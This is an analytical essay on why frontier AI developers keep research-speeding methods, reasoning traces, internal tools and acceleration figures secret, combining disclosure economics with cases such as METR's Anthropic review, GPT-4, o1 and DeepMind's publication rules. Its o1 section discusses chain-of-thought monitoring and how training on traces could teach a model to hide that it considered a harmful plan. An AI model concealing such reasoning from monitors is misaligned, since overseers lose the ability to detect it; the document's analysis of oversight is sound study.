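# Competitive secrecy about methods that speed up AI research

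## What developers keep secret and what that could hide

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish part of what they know and keep the rest to themselves. They release models, benchmark scores and long safety documents. They seldom explain in full how they trained a model, and they never sell some of the software their own researchers work with. One reason is competition. A rival that learns a method can copy it without paying for the failed experiments that came before it, and what a company loses in this way is a proprietary cost. (Companies may also have political reasons for silence, such as avoiding regulation, but the subject here is competition.)

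Many industries guard their methods, but in AI the product now does some of the research behind its next version. If AI speeds that research up, the speed-up happens inside a handful of firms. Governments and independent researchers mostly have to estimate its size from public papers, released models, benchmark scores, company statements and system cards (the documents on capabilities and risks that a developer publishes alongside a model). Relying on this public record may lead them to underestimate the speed-up, or to overestimate it, since a company can publish a flattering number and withhold the information others need to check it.

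### Terms

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and collecting data), running them, and analysing the results. AI can help with any one of these, for example by suggesting a hypothesis, or carry out the whole sequence.

A training recipe is the data, algorithms, settings and sequence of steps that a developer uses to train a model. It might specify, for example, how much computer code to mix into the training text and when to add it. Recipes have grown longer because improvements increasingly come from "post-training", the work on a model after its initial training, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*.

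A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text a model generates before its answer. Given a hard integral, a model might write out two substitutions that fail and a third that works, while the user sees only the result. According to Bengio and colleagues, letting models use more computing power for these steps has brought especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. OpenAI hid the raw traces of o1, its first reasoning model, from users.

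Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). For example, a small company could ask a rival's chatbot a million questions and train its own model on the replies.

Research tooling is the software, agents and models that a developer uses to design, run and analyse its own AI experiments. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Google's engineers, for example, have "Gemini for Google", an internal-only coding assistant that *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes as trained on proprietary data.

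Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can also use it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, according to a company figure cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Companies commonly use models internally for months before releasing them. The disclosure lag is the time between the first internal use of a method or model and the public learning of it.

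### Four things a company can withhold

"Secrecy" covers several decisions that a company can make separately. It can withhold:

- the method, such as a change to the training recipe;
- the model's reasoning, by showing users an answer or a summary in place of the trace;
- the tool or model that its researchers use, by never selling it or by selling it late;
- the figure for how much faster its research has become.

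These four differ greatly in value to a competitor. A rival can copy a method directly and can train a student on reasoning traces. It could start using a research tool the day it went on sale, which is why Delaney and Acharya expect companies to keep such tools in-house as they improve. The figure gives a rival almost nothing to copy, because reading that research at another firm runs twice as fast shows that the speedup is possible, and may add some pressure, but doesn't explain how to achieve it. So a company can publish the figure and hide the other three with little harm to its competitive position.

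In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Anthropic had let METR examine internal data and interview staff for about eleven weeks, but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR reported that the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that what drives the speed-up is "commercially sensitive" and that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

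Readers may also be unable to check a document that has no redactions. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found no redactions that the company had asked it to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the section relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, none of them public. Readers had only the company's summary of the results, so they could not redo the analysis.

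### What "faster" means

Internal acceleration is a ratio of two rates of progress at the same developer:

$$A = \frac{\text{rate of AI progress with AI help}}{\text{rate of AI progress for the same work without it}}$$

If $A = 1$, AI makes no difference. If $A = 2$, the company makes two years of progress in one.

Nobody can observe how fast a company would progress without AI, since no company runs a second laboratory that doesn't use it. The usual substitute is the company's own earlier rate of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. But a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying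 chips faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, Infobae reports, but stressed how uncertain that share is.

This gives a rough estimate of $A$. If the old rate was 1, the new rate is 2, and AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, the company would be moving at 1.2 without that contribution. $A$ is then 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. It would be higher if the comparison were with a laboratory that used no AI at all, because the old rate already included some AI help.

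Companies more often publish other numbers, which readers easily mistake for $A$. The most common is the share of code that AI writes. By November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to a company figure that Pistillo and colleagues repeat. Such a share doesn't measure how fast research moves. It cannot exceed 100% however fast research becomes, and it could reach 100% without research getting any faster if engineers spent all the time they saved checking the agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues make a similar criticism of counts of effort, such as OpenAI's figure of 5.7 workdays of agent labour for every human workday. Chan and colleagues separate metrics for the extent of automation from metrics for the rate of AI progress.

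The volume of code is somewhat more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He still calculates, using standard economic models, that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which is a strong assumption now that code takes so little effort to produce. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

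Kwa's quantity is productivity uplift, meaning how much more work a researcher gets done with AI help. Uplift can be far larger than internal acceleration. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic staff with access to the most capable internal model put themselves at around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's models were improving at 1.9 times the old rate. The first number is relative to working without AI and the second to the company's own past, and METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. But a wide gap between the two would not be surprising even if every answer were accurate.

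Part of the gap comes from the tasks that AI does not speed up. Suppose that coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and that agents make it 12 times faster. The whole job then takes 0.6 + 0.4/12, or about 0.63, of the time it used to, which makes it about 1.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be less than 1.7 times. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The numbers in this example are invented, but the result is close to an outside estimate from early 2026. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

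The rest of the gap comes from compute. Researchers who write experiments faster still have to wait for the machines to run them. Pistillo and colleagues quote the researcher Noam Brown's estimate that a company staffed by "all the most brilliant people in the world", but with a hundredth of the compute, would probably make less progress than is being made today. If that is right, even a very large uplift in human work raises $A$ only modestly until the company can run more experiments or choose better ones.

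### An invented case

Suppose a company has several thousand agents running small training experiments. One of them tries an unusual ordering of the training data, and the change still improves results in larger tests. The company can now reach any given level of performance with 30% less compute.

It keeps its usual compute budget for the next model. Each unit of compute does the work of 1/0.7, or 1.43, of the old units, so the model comes out as if the company had spent 43% more. Five months later the company releases it with a table of benchmark scores and a line about improved training. Outsiders see a better model, with no method and no author attached. From that they could wrongly conclude that:

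- the company bought more chips;
- its human researchers had a good year;
- AI agents do not yet make discoveries that matter, since no paper credits one.

If the company had instead used the saving to train a model of the old quality for 30% less money, its benchmark scores would not have changed and outsiders would have seen nothing. Outsiders could just as easily overestimate what agents contributed. If an employee had found the change, a reader who knew that agents write 90% of the company's code might well credit the agents.

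How much the discovery sped up research depends on what the staff would have done without the agents. Suppose that, without AI, improvements in the company's methods halve its compute needs every year. A 30% cut is then worth about six months of ordinary progress. If the agents' discovery came on top of everything the staff would have found that year, the company made a year and a half of progress in twelve months, and $A$ was 1.5. If a staff member would have tried the same ordering a few weeks later, $A$ was barely above 1. The released model is the same in both cases, and publishing the recipe would not show which one occurred. The people best placed to judge that are the company's own employees.

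### Two questions for the evidence

Developers may withhold information that bears on how much research is speeding up inside their companies. Even if they clearly do, that would not settle whether secrecy lowers outside estimates of the speedup, because outsiders can be wrong for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

At the end of 2024, a wave of articles declared that AI progress had hit a wall. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a model with record scores on several of the hardest benchmarks, and many mainstream outlets ignored it. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. These scores were public, but people overlooked them because the gains came in specialised work that few readers do. Fuller disclosure of training recipes would not have helped them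 notice.

Public data can also reveal a speed-up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, compared four capability metrics in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* and found a clear acceleration in several of them around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The group warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Such an analysis can show when the pace of progress in released models changed, but it cannot separate the work of AI systems from that of human researchers, and it leaves out models that companies have not released.

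That omission makes some difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump, at the Mythos model, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks the newer internal models rule that out, and including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

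Both observations suggest that outsiders' estimates are too low. But they come from one company in one autumn, and the change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position may gain from appearing to move fast. METR reached its conclusions independently, but Anthropic decided which parts of the evidence readers could see.

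## What economic theory predicts about keeping methods secret

Economists distinguish product innovations, such as a new plastic, from process innovations, such as a cheaper way of making an old one. Process innovations are usually easier to keep secret, because a rival can buy a product and take it apart but can't buy access to the factory. In AI, a released model is a product, and any competitor can open an account and query it. The training recipe and research tooling behind the model are processes. A model's outputs probably reveal more about how it was made than a sheet of plastic does, since a competitor can train a student model on them, but they don't reveal the order of the training data or the experiments that failed.

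### What manufacturers reported

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research executives, covering 130 lines of business in US manufacturing, how well companies can protect an innovation from competitors. The executives rated each means of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Their average ratings were:

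| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time over competitors | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Secrecy was more effective than patents at protecting processes, but less effective at protecting products. Levin and colleagues attribute this to companies' motives as well as their abilities. A company wants customers to know about an improved product, so it advertises the product and sells it to people who can examine it. It has no such reason to reveal an improved process. A patent also requires its holder to publish the invention, and Levin and colleagues suggest that companies sometimes forgo process patents to avoid disclosing the details, or even the fact that they have innovated. Hiding a method's existence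 affects outside estimates of progress more than hiding its details, because outsiders can't account for a method they don't know about.

Patents did best in drugs and other chemicals, where a company can show that a copied molecule is identical to its own. Executives rated process patents only 3.3 in computers and 3.2 in semiconductors. A patent on a training recipe would probably be even weaker, because its holder would have to prove what a competitor did in a training run that no outsider could observe.

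The executives rated lead time even higher than secrecy, and those who rated one highly for processes tended to rate the other highly too. That makes sense if secrecy is partly a way of getting lead time. A company that needs a six-month head start only needs to keep its method secret for six months, and may not much mind if it gets out after that.

These ratings are opinions on a scale with no objective anchor, and the executives were describing their industry in general, not their own company's practice. The sample also left out companies without publicly traded shares, and so most start-ups. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a more concrete survey from 1994, which asked 1,478 US manufacturing laboratories what share of their own innovations each means of protection had protected effectively. The answers for processes averaged about 51% for secrecy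 and 23% for patents, and those for products averaged 51% and 35%. Secrecy therefore outscored patents for products as well, which doesn't fit the simple claim that a product can't be hidden. One possible reason is that a company can hide a product until it goes on sale, as AI developers do with unreleased models.

Hall, Helmers and colleagues later reviewed the economic literature on this choice and treated it as a trade-off between secrecy and patenting, which involves disclosure. The two surveys show that companies in many industries choose secrecy for their methods, but they did not cover whether outsiders misjudge those industries' progress as a result.

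### Why a company can't easily sell a method

A company that finds a method valuable to others could sell it instead of hiding it. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why this tends to fail in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose a laboratory offers a competitor, for $50 million, a trick that cuts training compute by 30%. The competitor can't assess the trick without knowing what it is, but once the laboratory explains it, the competitor no longer needs to pay. Legal rights over the use of the idea can make a sale possible, but Arrow doubted that any law could thoroughly protect something so intangible. Without such rights, the first buyer could also resell the idea at almost no cost.

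The remaining option is for the owner to use the idea. Arrow thought this was wasteful for society and often disappointing for the owner, since others may be better placed to exploit the idea. A leading AI developer has less reason to be disappointed, because it spends a great deal on compute and so is among the companies that gain most from a 30% saving.

Arrow expected companies to have the most difficulty profiting from knowledge whose main use is in producing more knowledge. Its value is harder to estimate than that of a better way to make a commodity, and the company that finds it has more trouble collecting payment from everyone who builds on it. It is therefore likely to be profitable only if the company can keep others from using it. Methods that speed up AI research are this kind of knowledge. Arrow also pointed out that restricting the use of knowledge makes research as a whole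 less efficient, because each project can't draw on what the others have learned.

Secrets still leak. Arrow named two routes: people change jobs, and using an idea productively reveals at least part of it.

A buyer who can't inspect an idea might offer what similar ideas have usually been worth. That offer is too low for an unusually good idea, so its owner has a reason to prove that it is better than average. Theories of disclosure start from the same situation, with investors in place of the buyer.

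### Why silence should fail

Suppose many companies each have one new method, worth somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Investors can't see the method's value. Each company wants investors to value the company as highly as possible, and it can either publish proof of its method's value, at no cost, or say nothing.

If no company published, investors would value each one at the average, 0.5. A company whose method is worth 0.8 would then gain by publishing, as would every other company above 0.5. Once they had published, investors would know that the remaining companies were worth between 0 and 0.5, and would value them at 0.25. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 would then gain by publishing, which would lower the average of the rest to 0.125. This would continue until only a company worth nothing had no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling, and Grossman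 and Milgrom each set it out in 1981. The same argument applies to any cutoff $t$ above 0. If every company below $t$ stayed silent, investors would value them at $t/2$, and a company just below $t$ would gain by publishing.

If AI developers behaved like this, outsiders would know every method worth knowing about. They plainly don't, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for AI developers. The argument holds only if publication is free and truthful, and if investors know that each company has something to report and think less of a company that doesn't report it.

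### What a cost of publishing changes

Robert Verrecchia (1983), an accounting scholar, dropped the assumption that publishing is free. A company that publishes now pays a proprietary cost $c$. If investors value a silent company at $P$, a company with a method worth $x$ publishes when

$$x - c > P.$$

If publishing has the same fixed cost $c$ for every company, companies with better methods gain more from it. So all companies above some threshold $t$ publish and the rest stay silent. Investors work this out and value the silent companies at their average, $t/2$. A company at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so $t - c = t/2$, and therefore $t = 2c$.

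If publishing costs 0.2, companies worth more than 0.4 publish, and investors correctly value the silent ones at their average of 0.2. (This and the later numerical examples are illustrations, not based on data.) A company worth 0.9 publishes and keeps 0.7 after the cost. A company worth 0.3 would keep only 0.1 after publishing, so it stays silent and is valued at 0.2. If the cost rose above 0.5, no company would publish.

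If disclosure has a fixed cost, the companies that stay silent are the ones with weaker methods, so an outsider who sees no report of a breakthrough from a company should lower their estimate of its methods. This result counts against the view that AI developers are hiding their most impressive work.

But a fixed cost of disclosure seems wrong for training methods, because a competitor gains very little from learning how to save 1% of its compute but can train a better model within months if it learns how to save 30%. The classical models treat the cost of disclosure as independent of the information gap between a company and outsiders. In *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020) let the two rise together, so disclosure costs a company more when outsiders know less.

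A cost that rises with the value of the method can reverse the pattern. Let the cost be $0.8x^2$. It is negligible for a poor method and takes four fifths of the value of the best. A company publishes when $x - 0.8x^2 > P$, and the left side now climbs to a peak of about 0.31 at $x = 0.625$ and then falls. So companies can stay silent at both ends, below some value $a$ and above some value $b$, and investors value them at the average of the two groups together:

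$$P = \frac{a^2/2 + (1 - b^2)/2}{a + (1 - b)}$$

Companies at $a$ and at $b$ are both indifferent between publishing and staying silent when $a \approx 0.28$, $b \approx 0.97$ and $P \approx 0.22$. A company at 0.6 publishes because it loses 0.29 by doing so and keeps 0.31, which is more than $P$. A company at 0.1 would keep only 0.09 if it published, and the company with the best possible method, at 1, would keep only 0.2, so both stay silent.

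This is only one of three equilibria. If investors assume that a silent company has nothing, every company with a method of any value gains by publishing. If they assume that a silent company is average, worth 0.5, nobody publishes, because no company could keep more than 0.31 by publishing. The equilibrium with two silent groups lies between these and is unstable. If investors valued silent companies at 0.25 instead of 0.22, more good companies would stay silent, the average value of the silent group would rise to 0.34, and soon every company would be silent. A slightly lower valuation would lead towards full publication. So with this cost, the amount of secrecy depends heavily on how companies expect investors to interpret silence.

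If the cost of publishing rises more sharply, there is only one possible outcome. Suppose the cost stays at 0.2 for methods worth up to 0.9 but is 1 for anything better, because competitors would copy it at once and take the whole advantage. Companies with methods worth more than 0.9 then stay silent, as do those with methods worth less than about 0.59, and investors value all of them at about 0.39. Companies between 0.4 and 0.59 would have published if the cost had been 0.2 for everybody. Here they stay silent, because investors value silent companies more highly when some of them may have excellent methods.

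### When outsiders end up too low

In all these examples, investors value silent companies correctly on average but misjudge individual ones. When the cost jumps at 0.9, they assign the same value of 0.39 to a company whose method is worth 0.95 and one whose method is worth 0.05. These errors cancel out across a hundred companies, but they may not across the handful that build the most capable AI models. This matters to anyone who wants to know how fast the fastest of them is moving, because that is the company investors undervalue most.

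For that to happen, the cost of publishing has to rise faster than the benefit over at least part of the range, and far enough that silence becomes the better choice. With a cost of $0.8x^2$, for example, the cost starts rising faster than the benefit at 0.625, but companies keep publishing up to 0.97.

AI methods plausibly meet this condition. The main competitors are few and well equipped, so they could use a good method at full scale straight away. A method that speeds up research also helps a competitor find further methods, so the loss from disclosing it may compound. But the benefits of publishing probably rise too, since an exceptional paper attracts investors and researchers in a way that a modest one doesn't. An unlisted company can get some of these benefits without publishing, by showing investors its results under a confidentiality agreement, which weakens its reason to publish.

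Outsiders can also go wrong in a simpler way, by failing to think about silence at all. Suppose that readers want to know the average value of methods across the whole industry, which is 0.50 in every example. Some readers count an unpublished method as nonexistent. Others assume that silent companies are like the average company. They would arrive at these estimates:

| Cost of publishing | Companies that stay silent | True average of the silent | Industry estimate, silence counted as 0 | Industry estimate, silence counted as 0.5 |
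|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every method | below 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 0.8x² | below 0.28 and above 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 0.2, but 1 above 0.9 | below 0.59 and above 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.58 |

Readers who assume that a silent company has found nothing underestimate the industry at all three disclosure costs, even when companies hide only their weaker methods. The error is largest when companies hide their best methods too. Readers who assume that a silent company is average overestimate the industry in all three cases. The direction of the error therefore depends on what readers assume about silent companies. Someone who concludes that AI agents make no important discoveries because no paper credits one is making the first assumption.

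### Figures that cost little to reveal

A company may also keep secret its figure for how much its own research has sped up, though a competitor can't use that figure to train a model, as it could a method. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure could change a company's future earnings, before deducting senior management's pay. Dye found it easy to see why companies rarely disclose such information, but was puzzled that managers also withhold information that would change the share price but not earnings, such as their own forecast of the year's profit.

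His explanation is that outsiders don't know whether the managers have the information at all. Suppose that half of all companies have measured something, with values again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that half haven't. Publishing is free, but a company that hasn't measured has nothing to publish and can't prove that it has nothing. Investors who meet a silent company must then average over two possibilities. It may have no figure, in which case their best guess is 0.5, or it may have a figure below the threshold $t$ and be hiding it. At the threshold a company gets the same valuation either way, so

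$$t = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times t \times t/2}{0.5 + 0.5 \times t}$$

and $t$ comes to about 0.41. Companies with figures above that publish. Those with lower figures hide among the companies that never measured. The unravelling stops early because silence has an innocent explanation. If investors believed that 90% of companies had a figure, the threshold would drop to about 0.24, since so few silent companies could then be innocent.

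AI developers can often withhold unfavorable figures on research speed without detection, because outsiders seldom know which quantities a company has measured or how many versions of a measurement it tried. A company that ran a careful study and found that its agents hardly helped could keep quiet and look like a company that had run no study. The published figures would then be the flattering ones, and a reader who took them as typical would overestimate how much AI speeds up research across the industry.

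The same company may therefore keep a method secret because it is too good to share and withhold a figure because it is disappointing.

### Announcing the result without the method

This difference raises a serious objection to the idea that secrecy makes outsiders underestimate internal acceleration. If announcing the size of a speed-up does a company almost no harm, a company with a large speed-up has a strong reason to announce it, and outsiders can learn its size without learning the methods. Something close to this happened with METR's estimate for Anthropic.

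One reply is that competitors learn from an announcement what is possible and sometimes where to look. Arrow gives the example of a metal that elaborate tests show to be resistant to high heat. Another inventor who hears of this may start testing chemically related metals. He is using the discovery without copying anything, and he would owe the first inventor something if a patent system could track such debts. Arrow describes research more generally as a sequence of decisions. At the start the researcher has little reason to prefer one line of work to another, and each result makes some lines look better than others. A competitor's result can guide these decisions too.

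How much an announcement helps rivals depends on how specific it is. Suppose a rival has 20 ideas for saving compute, exactly one of which works, and each takes a month to test. Finding the one that works by testing them in random order takes 10.5 months on average. If the rival reads that a competitor saved 30% of its compute by reordering its training data, and only four of the 20 ideas involve data order, the average search falls to 2.5 months. Such an announcement hurts the competitor even though it doesn't explain how to reorder the data.

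If the rival reads only that research at the other company runs twice as fast, all 20 ideas remain and the search still takes 10.5 months. The news would help a rival that had doubted whether any of the ideas worked and had not begun to look, because it shows that looking is worthwhile. But the leading developers already use AI agents heavily in their own research and hardly need persuading. The reply is therefore weak for an overall figure, and the objection mostly holds. The reply gets stronger as a company gives more detail, such as which stage of research sped up or which kind of experiment the agents now choose for themselves.

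Another weakness of the objection is that an announcement works only if people believe it. In the models of Grossman, Milgrom and Verrecchia, a company that discloses something also proves it. A company can't prove that it has doubled its rate of progress just by saying so, and the evidence includes the experiments, tools and internal models that it wants to keep from competitors. This is close to Arrow's difficulty with selling an idea, except that the company wants the public's belief rather than its money. Suppose one company has doubled its rate of progress, another has reached 1.2 times its old rate, and both announce a doubling. Readers who suspect that half of such claims are inflated in this way, but can't tell which, would estimate about 1.6 for each company, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

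## Company documents: the reasons given for withholding methods

According to economic theory, AI developers have a motive to hide their methods. Several have also stated their motives in technical reports, launch posts and interviews. The main cases are OpenAI's silence about how it built GPT-4, its decision to hide o1's reasoning traces, Google DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing papers, and Anthropic's limits on what Claude Fable 5 would do for AI researchers.

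### GPT-4, March 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presents exam results and benchmark scores at length but describes the method in a few lines. It says that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the usual design for language models, and that OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text, then fine-tuned it using human feedback. OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the details of the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

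OpenAI did publish one result about a method that speeds up research. Tuning the training setup on a model of GPT-4's size would have cost too much, so the company wanted to learn from much smaller models. That works only if the small models' results predict the large one's. OpenAI fitted this curve to the small models:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $L$ is a model's final error in predicting text, $C$ is its training compute, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error soon after the training run began, using models trained with a thousand to ten thousand times less compute than GPT-4. Competitors learned that such predictions are possible and which equation fits, but not which infrastructure and optimisation methods made the results so predictable. OpenAI also rescaled the compute axis of its graph so that GPT-4 sat at 1, which prevented readers from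 working out how much compute it had used.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that competition was a bigger reason than safety for the company's secrecy. In *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'* (Kahn, 2023), he said that OpenAI was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that it did not want commercial rivals to replicate GPT-4 quickly. He told Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models became capable of more harm.

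Vincent also asked about copyright, which OpenAI had not listed as a reason. Developers train models on material scraped from the internet, some of it probably copyrighted. Independent artists and the stock-photo company Getty Images were already suing several makers of AI image generators. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the model's size. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in its data. His silence doesn't show that legal worries influenced the decision, but a company has little reason to mention such worries in a technical report.

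Other developers were making similar choices by early 2024. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, Albergotti (2024) reported that Anthropic said it still published all its safety research but withheld findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, told Albergotti that large technology companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

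### The hidden reasoning of o1, September 2024

OpenAI's next major decision concerned the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), the post that introduced o1, reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. It attributed the gain to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, which taught the model to use its chain of thought well. Two graphs showed accuracy rising with the compute spent on this training and with the compute spent on each answer. This gave competitors a substantial hint about where to look. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, predicted in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) that other laboratories would start to replicate some of the results.

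OpenAI printed o1-preview's traces for several chosen problems, but it decided not to show users the raw traces of their own queries. OpenAI named three factors it had weighed:

- user experience;
- competitive advantage;
- the option of monitoring the model by reading its chain of thought.

It introduced the reasons with the word "including", so there may have been others. It spent most of a paragraph on monitoring and did not explain competitive advantage.

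OpenAI did not mention distillation in the post. Outsiders inferred that motive, including Willison, who took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training models on reasoning work it had paid for. This is a natural reading because a trace contains intermediate steps that a student model would otherwise have to learn for itself, although experiments would have to show how much those steps help a copier. It also fits OpenAI's decision to print a few examples, since a handful of traces is far too little to train on.

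ChatGPT users saw a summary written by a model instead of the trace. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages but didn't name any. It said it tried to partly make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. Willison pointed out that developers who used o1 through OpenAI's programming interface paid for the hidden text at the same rate as for the answer but received none of it, so they couldn't see where a complex prompt had gone wrong.

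Monitoring is the only one of these reasons that OpenAI argued for. If a trace accurately records how a model reached its answer, staff can check it for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. OpenAI wrote that for this to work, the model must be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train the model to follow its policies in the trace. But a trace without such training may contain things that OpenAI would not want users to read. Monitoring is therefore a reason to leave the trace unaltered, and it justifies hiding the trace only when combined with the worry about what users would see.

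In the same post, OpenAI reported that integrating its policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach a model human values. It had taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them. On difficult harmful prompts, including attempts to trick the model, o1-preview responded safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. This appears to contradict the statement that OpenAI could not train policy compliance into the chain of thought.

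The two passages are compatible if OpenAI taught the model to think about the rules but never penalised a trace for breaking them. Suppose a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's house. The model might recall the rule against this, consider helping anyway, and then refuse. If training judged only the refusal, it would not push the model to hide that it had considered helping. OpenAI did not say whether training worked this way. Even if it did, training the model to reason about safety rules would affect its trace whenever such a rule came up, so the trace would not be entirely unaltered. Monitoring would be most trustworthy for behaviour that this training didn't cover.

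The monitoring rationale also can't explain why OpenAI withheld the traces from developers who would have accepted unpleasant text. OpenAI could have given them the raw traces with a warning and kept monitoring the traces for signs of manipulation. Competitive advantage does explain this, because a developer with the raw traces could train another model on them. Fear of bad publicity could also explain it, since newspapers can report unpleasant text from a developer's account.

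A developer that releases its model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) can't hide the model's reasoning traces, because anyone who runs the model on their own computers can read everything it generates. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 this way in January 2025. Among companies that keep their weights private, showing summaries instead of raw traces became common that year. Anthropic showed the raw traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, then began summarising the longer traces of its Claude 4 models in May. Google replaced Gemini's raw traces with summaries the same month.

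Hiding traces probably has only a small direct effect on outside estimates of AI progress, because outsiders can still see whether the final answer is right. However, they can no longer check how the model reached it. A model can reach the same answer to a research problem by recognising the problem from its training data or by working out a new approach, and the difference matters to someone who wants to know whether AI can do new research.

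### DeepMind's publication rules, April 2025

Google DeepMind built its reputation on published science, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy were meant to protect the company's edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research more widely.

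The embargo lengthens the disclosure lag, and even a constant lag makes outsiders underestimate the pace of research when that pace is increasing. Suppose a company's methods become twice as efficient every year and its papers come out six months late. Readers are half a year behind, but they get the rate of improvement right. If efficiency then starts to increase fourfold a year, the papers show the old rate for six more months. Introducing an embargo also makes the company seem to slow down temporarily, because papers that would have appeared in the first six months appear later.

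According to Nolan, the new approach particularly affected work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or could expose weaknesses in Google's products. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that researchers said the company had held back work that showed Google's own models performing less well, and work that highlighted weaknesses in OpenAI's. The same rules could therefore lead readers to underestimate how advanced DeepMind's research is and to overestimate how good its models are.

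Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind at the time, has since confirmed the general trend on the record, though not the specific rules. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), he attributed the change to commercial pressure and said that "some of those things can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. The article lists the retreat from open research among the things slowing AI down. But people at other leading laboratories usually told Albergotti that companies might as well publish, because researchers change employers so quickly.

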